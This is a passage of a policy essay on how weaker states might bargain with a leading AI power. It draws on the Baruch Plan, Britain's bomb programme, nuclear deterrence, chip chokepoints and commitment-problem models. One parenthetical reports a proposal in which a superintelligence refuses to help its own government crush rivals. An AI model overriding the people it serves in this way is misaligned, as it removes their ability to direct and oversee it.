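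The consultants thought a ban policed only by inspectors would fail. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run every mine and plant that could contribute to a weapon. Any such plant run by a national government would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what the government meant to do with it. Countries could still run power stations under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would spread its own plants around the world so that no country would have a large advantage if the system collapsed.

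The Authority would take control of raw materials first, production plants later and explosives last. The United States would disclose its knowledge in a similar order, starting with general theory and ending with how to build the bomb. Barnard and colleagues left the exact timetable to negotiation and set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They pointed out to American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still have its plants and be in "a favorable position".

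Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the offer. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, kept the Authority and the gradual transition but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. None of the five great powers would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

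The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft convention that put disarmament first.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns and runs all that could serve a weapons programme | The Authority runs the dangerous plants; private firms may mine and refine under its supervision | Governments keep them |
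| American bombs | The United States gives them up late in the process | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Inspection | The Authority inspects as part of its work | The Authority inspects, with guaranteed access | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
| Punishment | Other states respond to a violation | No state can veto it | Each state punishes violators under its own laws; the veto stays |

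On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report built on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to *1946*, a dispatch for the *New York Herald Tribune* (Kihss, 1946). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan never took effect.

The ten supporters included Britain, France, China and Canada, as well as Brazil, Egypt and Mexico. Under the plan, the last three would renounce a weapon they could not make and would receive civilian atomic energy and some protection from attack. Their votes fit the expectation that states with little leverage will join. But the votes are weak evidence, because a government that expected the Soviet Union to block the plan risked little by voting yes.

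### Why the Soviet Union refused

Soviet officials objected most strongly to the order of the steps. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko called the American proposals one-sided, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, and complained that the proposals postponed a ban on the bomb indefinitely. Henry Wallace, Truman's own secretary of commerce, had made a similar criticism. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits, and that the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

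Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of what these negotiations can teach about governing later technologies. The United States could survey Soviet resources, then end the process and lose almost nothing. Gromyko's sequence was just as one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Since only the United States had bombs, any sequence would have left one side exposed.

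The Soviet government also distrusted the international body proposed to control atomic energy, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling organisation would in practice be American. An AI leader that offered to place its models under an international body would meet the same objection if the leader's allies held most of the votes.

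Inspection was a separate difficulty. Inspectors would have learned where Soviet mines and atomic plants were, which would have helped American planners to bomb them, and would have opened a closed society to foreigners. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections thorough enough for Washington that Moscow would not have seen as a threat to its existence. In July 1946, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee of the commission that the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

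Soviet diplomats later softened this position. Cables discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 the foreign minister, Molotov, told Stalin the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for omitting control. Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection bodies. In June 1947 the Soviet government proposed periodic inspections with access to any atomic enterprise. But the inspectors could only make recommendations, and the Security Council, with its veto, would decide on punishment. The cables suggest that Stalin was answering criticism more than preparing to let inspectors in.

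Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center concludes that his close attention to the talks does not show he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He could use the talks to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

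Stalin could also refuse without much immediate danger. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and had great difficulty selecting targets. An attack would probably have started a general war in which Soviet troops overran much of Europe. The war-weary American public also gave little support to calls for a preventive attack, such as Bertrand Russell's.

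It is less clear whether the United States wanted its offer to succeed. The consultants probably did, but Zaidi and Dafoe say Baruch and his associates were content with no deal because they expected the American lead to last for decades. By the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope it had and was continuing the talks for propaganda. One historian they cite suspects Baruch designed his plan as propaganda from the start. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, however, calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control, which is fair to the consultants' work but generous to Baruch's negotiating.

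Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to make the talks fail. The Soviet bomb programme seems the strongest, because it began before the offer and did not depend on the plan's terms. This judgement is tentative, since historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. If it is right, removing the veto clause or changing the order of disarmament would have embarrassed Stalin but not persuaded him. China's government, with an AI industry of its own, could similarly object to the details of a settlement it had no intention of joining, and an AI leader would find it hard to know whether better terms would change its answer.

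### How Britain joined and insured itself

Britain started an organised bomb programme before the United States did, but paused it during the war and sent its scientists to join the American project. In 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent, and in 1944 they agreed to continue their cooperation after the war. They kept the later agreement secret from most officials. Truman did not know of it when he took office, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that he ignored it once he found out.

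In November 1945 Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. The following April he told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that this did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant. In August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to pass secret atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain. Congress was closing off the technology to America's closest partner in the same summer that Baruch was offering to share it with the world.

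Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb on 8 January 1947, nine days after Britain had voted for the Baruch Plan. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Attlee later explained that NATO did not yet exist and that the United States might have withdrawn into isolation again. In Ikenberry's terms, Britain's leaders feared abandonment as well as domination, and their own bomb offered some protection against both.

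Britain continued to move closer to the United States while it built the bomb. It let American bombers use British airfields in 1948 and helped to found NATO in 1949. Britain could pursue both the bomb and the alliance because the bomb was meant to deter the Soviet Union, which the United States also wanted to deter. American officials had doubts about a second bomb programme, but they needed airfields within range of Soviet targets.

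Barnard and colleagues had acknowledged that the United States shared part of its monopoly with Britain and Canada, above all in raw materials and theoretical knowledge. In January 1948 Britain let the United States have two years' output from the mines of the Belgian Congo, the best source of scarce uranium ore. Britain also gave up its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. That right was the leader's written promise of restraint towards its ally, and it had lasted less than five years. Britain received little in return, only a limited exchange of technical information that did not include how to make weapons.

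Progress was slow without American help. Talks on closer cooperation broke down in 1950 after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British team who had given secrets of the wartime project to the Soviet Union. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful.

American policy changed after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 and Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb the following month. President Eisenhower wanted closer scientific cooperation with allies, and in 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act to let the United States share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" of its own. Only Britain met that condition. In July the two governments signed an agreement covering weapon designs and a reactor for submarines.

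Britain therefore received the most help when it needed it least, after its own programme had shown that the American ban could no longer keep the bomb from it and that it had something to contribute. This success also made Britain more dependent on the United States, because it then adopted American warhead designs and later bought American missiles to carry its warheads.

Japan could try something similar by signing an AI settlement while building its own models. The British case suggests that the leader might tolerate this, and might even offer better terms once those models were good. But Britain began with veterans of the American project, and American officials changed their minds only after a Soviet success. A country without comparable expertise, such as Kenya, could not insure itself this way.

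### How far the comparison with AI holds

American officials disagreed about how long their lead would last. In September 1944 the government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected the American and British advantage to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, usually said after the war that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant wanted an international agreement because they thought the monopoly would be short, whereas people who believed Groves had less reason to make concessions. An AI leader as overconfident as Groves might miss the period when its offer was worth most.

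Secrecy made the guess worse. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how Groves won arguments by pointing out that his critics had not seen his information. War planners knew little about America's atomic strength, and one of their plans, from January 1946, called for 196 atomic bombs when the country had only a handful. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe considered AI research more open than atomic research had been, but that difference has shrunk as companies have become more secretive. Much of an AI leader's government might now know as little about the leader's strength as those planners did.

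Falling behind for a few years may also matter more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state gains little from further weapons once its forces can survive an attack and retaliate, so the Soviet Union could build the bomb late and still get most of the protection it wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI stops being valuable. A state that refused a settlement and matched the leader's present systems four years later might still be four years behind. If China's nuclear deterrent held, as Fearon expects, China would be less exposed than other states.

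Verification would probably be harder than it was for atomic energy. The American plans started with uranium because nobody could make a bomb without nuclear raw materials. AI depends on advanced chips in a similar way, but businesses and hospitals also use them for ordinary work. Atomic energy had little commercial value in 1946, so an international authority could have taken it over without disrupting much of the economy. An authority with the same powers over AI would control a large part of modern industry.

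The consultants hoped to separate peaceful uses from military ones by denaturing reactor fuel. Other scientists, and Groves, soon criticised the idea as impractical, and later experience proved them right. An AI settlement might depend on a similar hope if it promised every member capable models with the dangerous abilities removed. The ability to design medicines may be hard to separate from the ability to help design a pathogen.

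The American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so it could hand them over if Congress agreed. Private companies own the most advanced American AI models, so Washington would have to buy, regulate or seize the models before it could place them under international control. Washington can withhold them much more easily, as the June 2026 cut-off showed. Private ownership gives allies a choice of American suppliers, which Attlee never had, but only while Washington permits the sales.

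## What leverage weaker states would keep, and for how long

To refuse an AI leader or get better terms from it, a weaker state would need something that the leader feared or wanted. In the 1940s the Soviet Union had an army that the United States feared, and Britain had airfields that American bombers needed. Today China and Russia have nuclear forces, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make products that American AI companies cannot yet buy elsewhere. Allies could also pool their money to build a frontier model (one as good as the best), and almost any country can turn to a Chinese supplier.

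### Nuclear forces

Fearon's argument that an AI leader could not conquer China or Russia depends on their second-strike capability, which is their nuclear forces' ability to survive an attack and retaliate. The leader could remove this capability by destroying every weapon at once, cutting the links between the rival's government and its forces, or shooting down any missiles that survived a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment concluded in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that AI would help with each method but probably not enough to remove the capability.

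Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But an attacker would have to find every submarine at once, because a single one can carry up to 200 warheads. The trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles are easier to find, since AI is good at picking out vehicles in satellite images. Their crews can respond by using netting and decoys and driving faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

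Cutting off the other side's leaders might not prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a response if the country has been destroyed. Missile defence is harder still, because warheads travel at about twenty times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that could cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

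*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) replies that these obstacles have lasted because they were too expensive to overcome, and that AI could make overcoming them cheap. Much of the price of a satellite or missile covers engineering and paperwork. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending at the two launch companies Pimpale examined. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

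The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar spent by the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Defence would have the advantage if the interceptor cost $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal, and cheap decoys would then give the attacker the advantage again. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the leader would need an enormous lead to neutralise China's missiles in this way.

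Lalwani and Winter-Levy are less confident that weaker states would keep their leverage after a sudden leap in AI, because the leader's advantage might grow faster than its rivals could adapt. China would see thousands of new satellites and have years to respond, but it might not notice if the leader became much better at analysing its existing data. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that governments generally take a very long time to modify strategic weapons systems.

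Specialists also disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be. Most academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would achieve little, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American governments have long planned on the assumption that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader that shared this assumption might put more pressure on China even if its first strike would leave some Chinese weapons intact.

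Nuclear weapons are more useful for refusing a settlement than for improving one. China could credibly threaten nuclear war over an attack on its territory or its government, but not over the price of medicines. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength and still cannot make it give way on what it values most. But North Korea's weapons have not made it rich. Britain would find it awkward to use its nuclear force as leverage against the United States, because its missiles are American.

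Countries without nuclear weapons lack this protection, but they may still have some leverage. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) doubts that even a state with a nuclear monopoly could reliably win everyday disputes, given how often nuclear powers have struggled against non-nuclear opponents.

### Chokepoints

If South Korea stopped selling memory chips, American AI companies would soon have to slow their expansion. A Dutch ban on sales of ASML's lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because the machines that TSMC, Samsung and Intel already own would keep working until they needed parts or repairs.

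Replacing these suppliers has been slow so far. ASML shipped its first prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips.

AI would probably speed up design more than construction and testing. Anton Leicht, whose case for joining rests partly on such dependencies, told Reed (2026) that discovering a new material a few months early matters little if the product takes 24 months to come off the production line. The same delays would slow a leader trying to replace ASML. But if Pimpale is right that engineering work makes up much of the cost of advanced hardware, millions of AI engineers could remove a large part of the difficulty. Several years is a reasonable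 guess for how long a leader with today's AI would need to replace ASML, but that guess could be badly wrong if AI began to improve itself quickly.

The leader could also retaliate. ASML develops its light sources in San Diego, so Washington could interrupt its production. Taiwan depends on American support against China, so it could hardly withhold processors from the United States. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* describes Judith Dada's proposal to combine several countries' strengths, including Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. A coalition could endure retaliation better than the Netherlands could alone, unless the leader split it with separate deals.

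### A frontier model built by allies

Leicht usually advises countries to buy American AI, but days after the June 2026 cut-off he worked out what it would take for allies to build their own frontier model. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) roughly estimates the cost at $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
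| Payments to limit opposition from voters and industry | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. The project would cost about half a percent of their combined output each year, which they could afford. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably take part, because they need American security guarantees. If everything went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after it started.

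The project would depend on the United States throughout. Washington could block the sale of Nvidia's chips, or cut off the coding agents that already do much of the work at AI companies. It could also retaliate by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to a block on chips by withholding lithography machines and raw materials, and memory chips if South Korea had joined. He hopes that Nvidia, which needs those supplies and wants more customers, would lobby for the project. But if the coalition committed its control of these supplies to protecting the project, it could not also use that control to bargain for access to American models.

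Leicht thinks a cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the leader would not solve the problem. Allies can buy the leader's best models instead, as long as they are for sale. If the leader withholds them, followers can no longer train their own models on the leader's outputs, and they fall further behind.

Two European AI executives still want Europe to compete in frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reports that Mistral's Arthur Mensch warned of "leftovers" if Europe gave up. Both executives run companies that would gain from European support, but the June cut-off makes their warning somewhat more credible.

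*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project led by the United States, with access to advanced chips as an incentive to join. Allies might get a voice in it, but they would still have no alternative to the American leader. Leicht does not expect a version independent of the United States to happen, and Washington has little reason to make concessions to avoid a project that nobody has funded.

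### Chinese and open-weight models

Kenya could contribute little to a $500 billion project, but it can download a Chinese model. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In mid-2025, Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* had put the gap at roughly half a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, where a short delay may matter most because attackers can exploit a weakness before defenders find it.

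A close substitute limits what the leader can demand. If the leader's terms became too expensive or intrusive, customers could switch to a slightly weaker model, and nobody can recall weights that a country has already downloaded. But Raschka's comparison excludes models that companies keep for their own use, so the real gap is probably wider. Chinese companies could also stop releasing their weights. Leicht suggested in 2025 that harmful misuse might force China to restrict them.

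### Four possible worlds

How much each kind of leverage is worth depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) proposes a matrix whose two variables are the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

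The matrix has four worlds. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. The combinations below for the other three are inferred from their names, and the last column is inferred from the speed of progress and the size of the gap.

| World | Progress | Gap | Bargaining power of weaker states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | High for states that control vital supplies, very low for most others |
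| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The leader can favour some customers, but the others have time to build alternatives |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | States can choose their supplier, but those slow to use AI fall behind |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | High for nearly everyone, since the leader has little to withhold |

In Chokepoint World, the United States would have the means and the motive to restrict its best systems. Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the beginnings of this in the June 2026 cut-off. Allies might lobby for privileged access, but most of the public would get none. Japan or the Netherlands could hurt the leader if it excluded them, whereas Kenya would have to rely on the leader's goodwill.

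If the gap were small, the leader would have much less to offer in a settlement. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes one future in which many companies reach the frontier cheaply and models resemble generic medicines. Kenya would then lose little by refusing the leader's terms, provided it could afford the chips and electricity.

The world in late 2026 is closest to Transform or Die, because progress is fast and the gap between publicly available models is small. Tighter restrictions, or a leap that Chinese companies could not copy, would move it towards Chokepoint World. Winter-Levy and his co-authors therefore recommend looking for chokepoints now. They consider chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI would endanger middle powers most.

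### Helping the leader while keeping a way out

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a plan for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that the United States might then produce roughly 99 percent of the world's output. Until then, he argues, the United States needs allies to stay ahead of China, and they should ask for something in return for their help.

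In the plan's first stage, allies support the United States and demand access to frontier AI in return. Their companies would get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access. To make a cut-off costly, they would host data centres, use American AI widely and invest in the companies that make it. Davidson also advises them to build factories, robots and batteries, but not their own frontier models. (A later stage would have superintelligence itself refuse to help the leader crush them.)

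Access to AI might be enough to keep weaker states prosperous. AI creates value only in combination with factories, workers, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete, their customers may keep much of the gain.

Davidson thinks the allies must also be willing to turn to China if Washington refuses. That would mean selling China the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to the United States. He acknowledges that governments are far from ready to discuss this.

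Washington would have good reason to doubt most versions of the threat. Taiwan could not make itself dependent on a government that claims the island, and Japan would strengthen the neighbour it fears most. South Korea sells chips to China but relies on American protection against the North. The Netherlands is far from China, so its threat is more believable, though it wants American help against Russia. If China used Dutch machines to learn how to make its own, the Netherlands would lose its leverage over both powers.

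Smaller steps would be easier to believe. The Dutch government could relax some controls on sales to China, or European ministries could run more of their services on Chinese open-weight models. Washington would notice, and European governments could reverse these steps if it offered better terms.

Under this plan, the more the allies help the United States pull ahead, the less it will need them. To address this, Davidson proposes that allies demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to this, especially one confident enough of its lead to consider abandoning its allies.

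### Leverage or dependence

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra thinks that using American AI more deeply would destroy Europe's leverage. Leicht proposes that American companies supply the models while Europe contributes its factories and industrial knowledge. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that this would extend Europe's dependency from the cloud into the factory.

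*'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) argues that the larger share of profits goes to whichever side has better alternatives. A manufacturer that gave one American company's AI system its trade secrets, prices and correspondence, and ran its production on that company's computers, would have no alternative left. According to the paper, a contract would probably not protect the manufacturer for long. European businesses also expected fair terms from app stores, but the stores had better alternatives because there were only two of them and two million apps.

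A simple bargaining model illustrates her point. Suppose the best American model would add 100 to a manufacturer's profits and an open-weight model would add 60, while the AI company could earn 10 from another customer. Each side receives what it could get without the deal, plus half of what the deal adds. The manufacturer gets 75 and the AI company gets 25. If deep integration makes switching so disruptive that the open-weight model is worth only 20, the manufacturer's share falls to 55.

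Leicht replies that the dependence would be mutual. AI companies cannot cure cancer without laboratories to test drugs and factories to make them, and they want sites and power for data centres that they struggle to build at home. Suppose the AI company in the example had invested so heavily in Europe that it would lose 20 by leaving, instead of gaining 10. The manufacturer would then get 70 even after integration.

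Caffarra's objection is convincing for an ordinary factory, which an AI company could lose without much harm. It is weaker for ASML or the South Korean memory makers, at least until the leader can replace them. Leicht's reply also assumes that the AI company decides whether to continue. In June 2026 the American government made that decision, and Leicht believes it did so without seriously considering the effect on allies.

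A manufacturer could protect itself by keeping its data and software ready to move. Caffarra points out that open-weight models have become much more competitive, so this is more practical than it was a few years ago. In the example, the manufacturer would keep an alternative worth close to 60, minus what it spent to stay ready.

### How leverage changes over time

The leverage from a chokepoint could grow before it disappears. A leader in a close race would want more chips every year, so a South Korean refusal to supply them might do the most damage shortly before the leader learned to manage without South Korea. The South Korean government would have trouble recognising that moment, because the leader would have good reason to hide its progress on substitutes. South Korea could therefore wait too long if it tried to use its leverage only when its position was strongest.

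Other options become more expensive with delay. Leicht told Reed that the allied project's cost would rise by about $100 billion for every six months lost. The project would also have to hire researchers who know the methods of the leading companies, which increasingly restrict what each employee learns. Leicht suggested in an interview with the podcast High Variance that middle powers may have only a few years to act. Winter-Levy and his co-authors note that Taiwan benefits today because it invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

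China and Russia would probably keep their leverage for longer, because their submarines and mobile missiles would remain hard to destroy even if both countries fell well behind in AI. But Pimpale warns that their options for preserving deterrence would work only if used before the gap became overwhelming. Arms control would also become harder, since a leader close to neutralising their forces would have little reason to accept limits. Kenya's or Indonesia's leverage lasts as long as Chinese models stay close to the frontier and remain available, which neither country can do much to influence.

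These pressures favour bargaining early, but a state can give away its leverage too early, as Britain did with its uranium in 1948. The Netherlands and South Korea could deliver machines and chips in instalments, each in return for access already provided. That would protect them for as long as the leader wanted the next instalment.

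## Why a promise from a rising power is hard to believe

Once the leader no longer wanted Dutch machines, the Netherlands would depend on a promise the leader made when it was weaker. China would face the same problem with higher stakes, because it would have to decide whether to interfere with the leader's AI project while it still could. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer over conflict fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

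### Why rational states may still fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because war is expensive, two governments that could foresee its result should both gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. He found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. They may have secrets about their strength or resolve, and a motive to bluff. Or one of them may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain, even if neither has any secrets.

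Fearon argues that a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. The usual explanation is that it expects the rival to attack later. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the danger to the United States was that Iraq might control enough oil to dictate terms to the countries that bought it, not that Iraq would invade. An AI leader could gain similar leverage by controlling access to the best models.

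This distrust can arise without bad motives. In Fearon's account, each government understands the other perfectly and knows that the other would rather avoid war. But a state that has grown stronger can get more than it once agreed to accept, and no higher authority stops it from demanding more.

### A worked example

Suppose that each year an AI leader and a nuclear-armed rival divide a prize worth 1, which stands for everything they dispute. Each values next year's prize at nine-tenths of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so getting the whole prize every year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

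If the rival fights now, it expects to get half of the prize forever, minus a loss of 1 from fighting, so fighting is worth 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4.

If the rival waits, the leader can give it at most the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. From next year the rival could win only a tenth of the prize by fighting, which would be worth 0.1/0.1 − 1 = 0, so the leader would have no need to offer it anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, while fighting now is worth 4, so the rival fights. Yet if war also costs the leader 1, a permanent equal split would give each side 5 instead of 4.

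Suppose the leader promises the rival 0.4 a year from next year, and the rival believes this with probability *r*. The promise is worth 0.9 × 0.4/0.1 = 3.6 if the leader keeps it and nothing if it does not. Waiting is worth 1 + 3.6*r*, so the rival holds back only if *r* is at least about 0.83. If the leader promised half the prize, *r* would need to be only about 0.67. But the leader would gain more by breaking the larger promise, so the rival would have more reason to doubt it.

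*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) calculates the most a rising state can credibly promise. Next year the leader could win nine-tenths of the prize by fighting, for a payoff of 0.9/0.1 − 1 = 8. It would never settle for less, so it can credibly promise the rival at most 2 of the remaining 10. Waiting would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the rival, still less than 4. Powell's general result is that bargaining can break down when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

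The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. If the rival's chance of winning a war fell from a half to a tenth in equal steps over seven years, the leader could keep the peace by giving the rival more than half of the prize each year. Gradual progress in AI could prevent a war in this way, but the rival would end up as weak as it would after a sudden shift.

The result is very different for a state like Kenya. Suppose it could win only 0.05 of the prize by fighting, even now. War would be worth 0.05/0.1 − 1 = −0.5, so it would accept almost any settlement, even one that gave it nothing. Its signature would therefore be no evidence that it believed the leader's promises.

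Fearon describes a similar problem with concessions that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought Leningrad's defence required them. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. The Netherlands would not fight the United States, but it could withhold chipmaking machines for a similar reason.

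Powell explains that states can avoid fighting over such concessions if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a single concession that shifts it sharply can lead to war. This supports delivering machines in instalments, although a long series of small concessions can still leave a state with very little. Closing a national AI programme would be harder to divide into steps, because a country that had lost its best researchers could not quickly get them back.

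### What the model leaves out

The example leaves out nuclear weapons, which is its most important omission for AI. It assumes that a war does the rival damage worth one year's prize. If the damage were worth more than four years' prize, the rival would do better to wait, and a nuclear war would surely do more damage than that. The example also assumes that the rival's prospects collapse once the leader has better AI. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to doubt this, since a state that can still destroy cities keeps much of its bargaining power. Together, the chapter and his 1995 article imply a smaller danger of war than the article does alone.

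The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic, arguing that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. That could be true if governments expected AI to defeat nuclear deterrence.

Historical cases suggest that fear of decline seldom causes a war by itself. In 1914 German leaders were more willing to risk a war because they feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have promised not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He also notes that German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so their fear does not fully explain why the war began.

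Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that this assumption can hide a cause of war, because a ruling faction may choose to fight if victory would help it stay in power, even when the country as a whole would gain more from a settlement. For the same reason, China's leaders might reject a settlement that would enrich the country if they thought American AI services would weaken the party's control.

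Powell adds that many models of war leave out the cost of arms. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. An AI race that took a growing share of two rivals' income would give both a reason to settle, but it could also tempt one to end the rivalry by force.

Better information does not always help either. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it concluded that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Letting Chinese inspectors see American AI projects would calm China only if what they found was reassuring.

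### Making a promise costly

Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists reassurance as one way to avert an attack on an AI project, alongside protecting the project and threatening retaliation. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, an act they call "trampling".

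A promise alone proves little, because a leader that planned to mistreat its rivals would make the same promises as one that did not. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would be unlikely to copy. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts these signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later.

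| Signal | When the state pays | What happens if it breaks its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | The cost stays the same | Building a military base in an ally's territory |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The cost stays the same | Maintaining that base |
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | It pays the cost | A public pledge that voters would enforce |
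| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost | It loses the refund | A deposit with a third party |

Sunk costs can help make a threat believable, but Patell and Guest argue that they are poorly suited to showing restraint. Suppose a rival will attack unless the leader reassures it, and the leader would lose 3 if attacked. A restrained leader would gain nothing by trampling the rival, while an aggressive one would gain 10. The table assumes that the signal prevents the attack in every row except the first.

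| What the leader does | Result for a restrained leader | Result for an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal, and the rival attacks | −3 | −3 |
| Pays a sunk cost of 2 | −2 | 8 |
| Pays a sunk cost of 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Accepts a penalty of 12 for breaking its promise | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts the same penalty, but trampling later becomes worth 50 | 0 | 38 |

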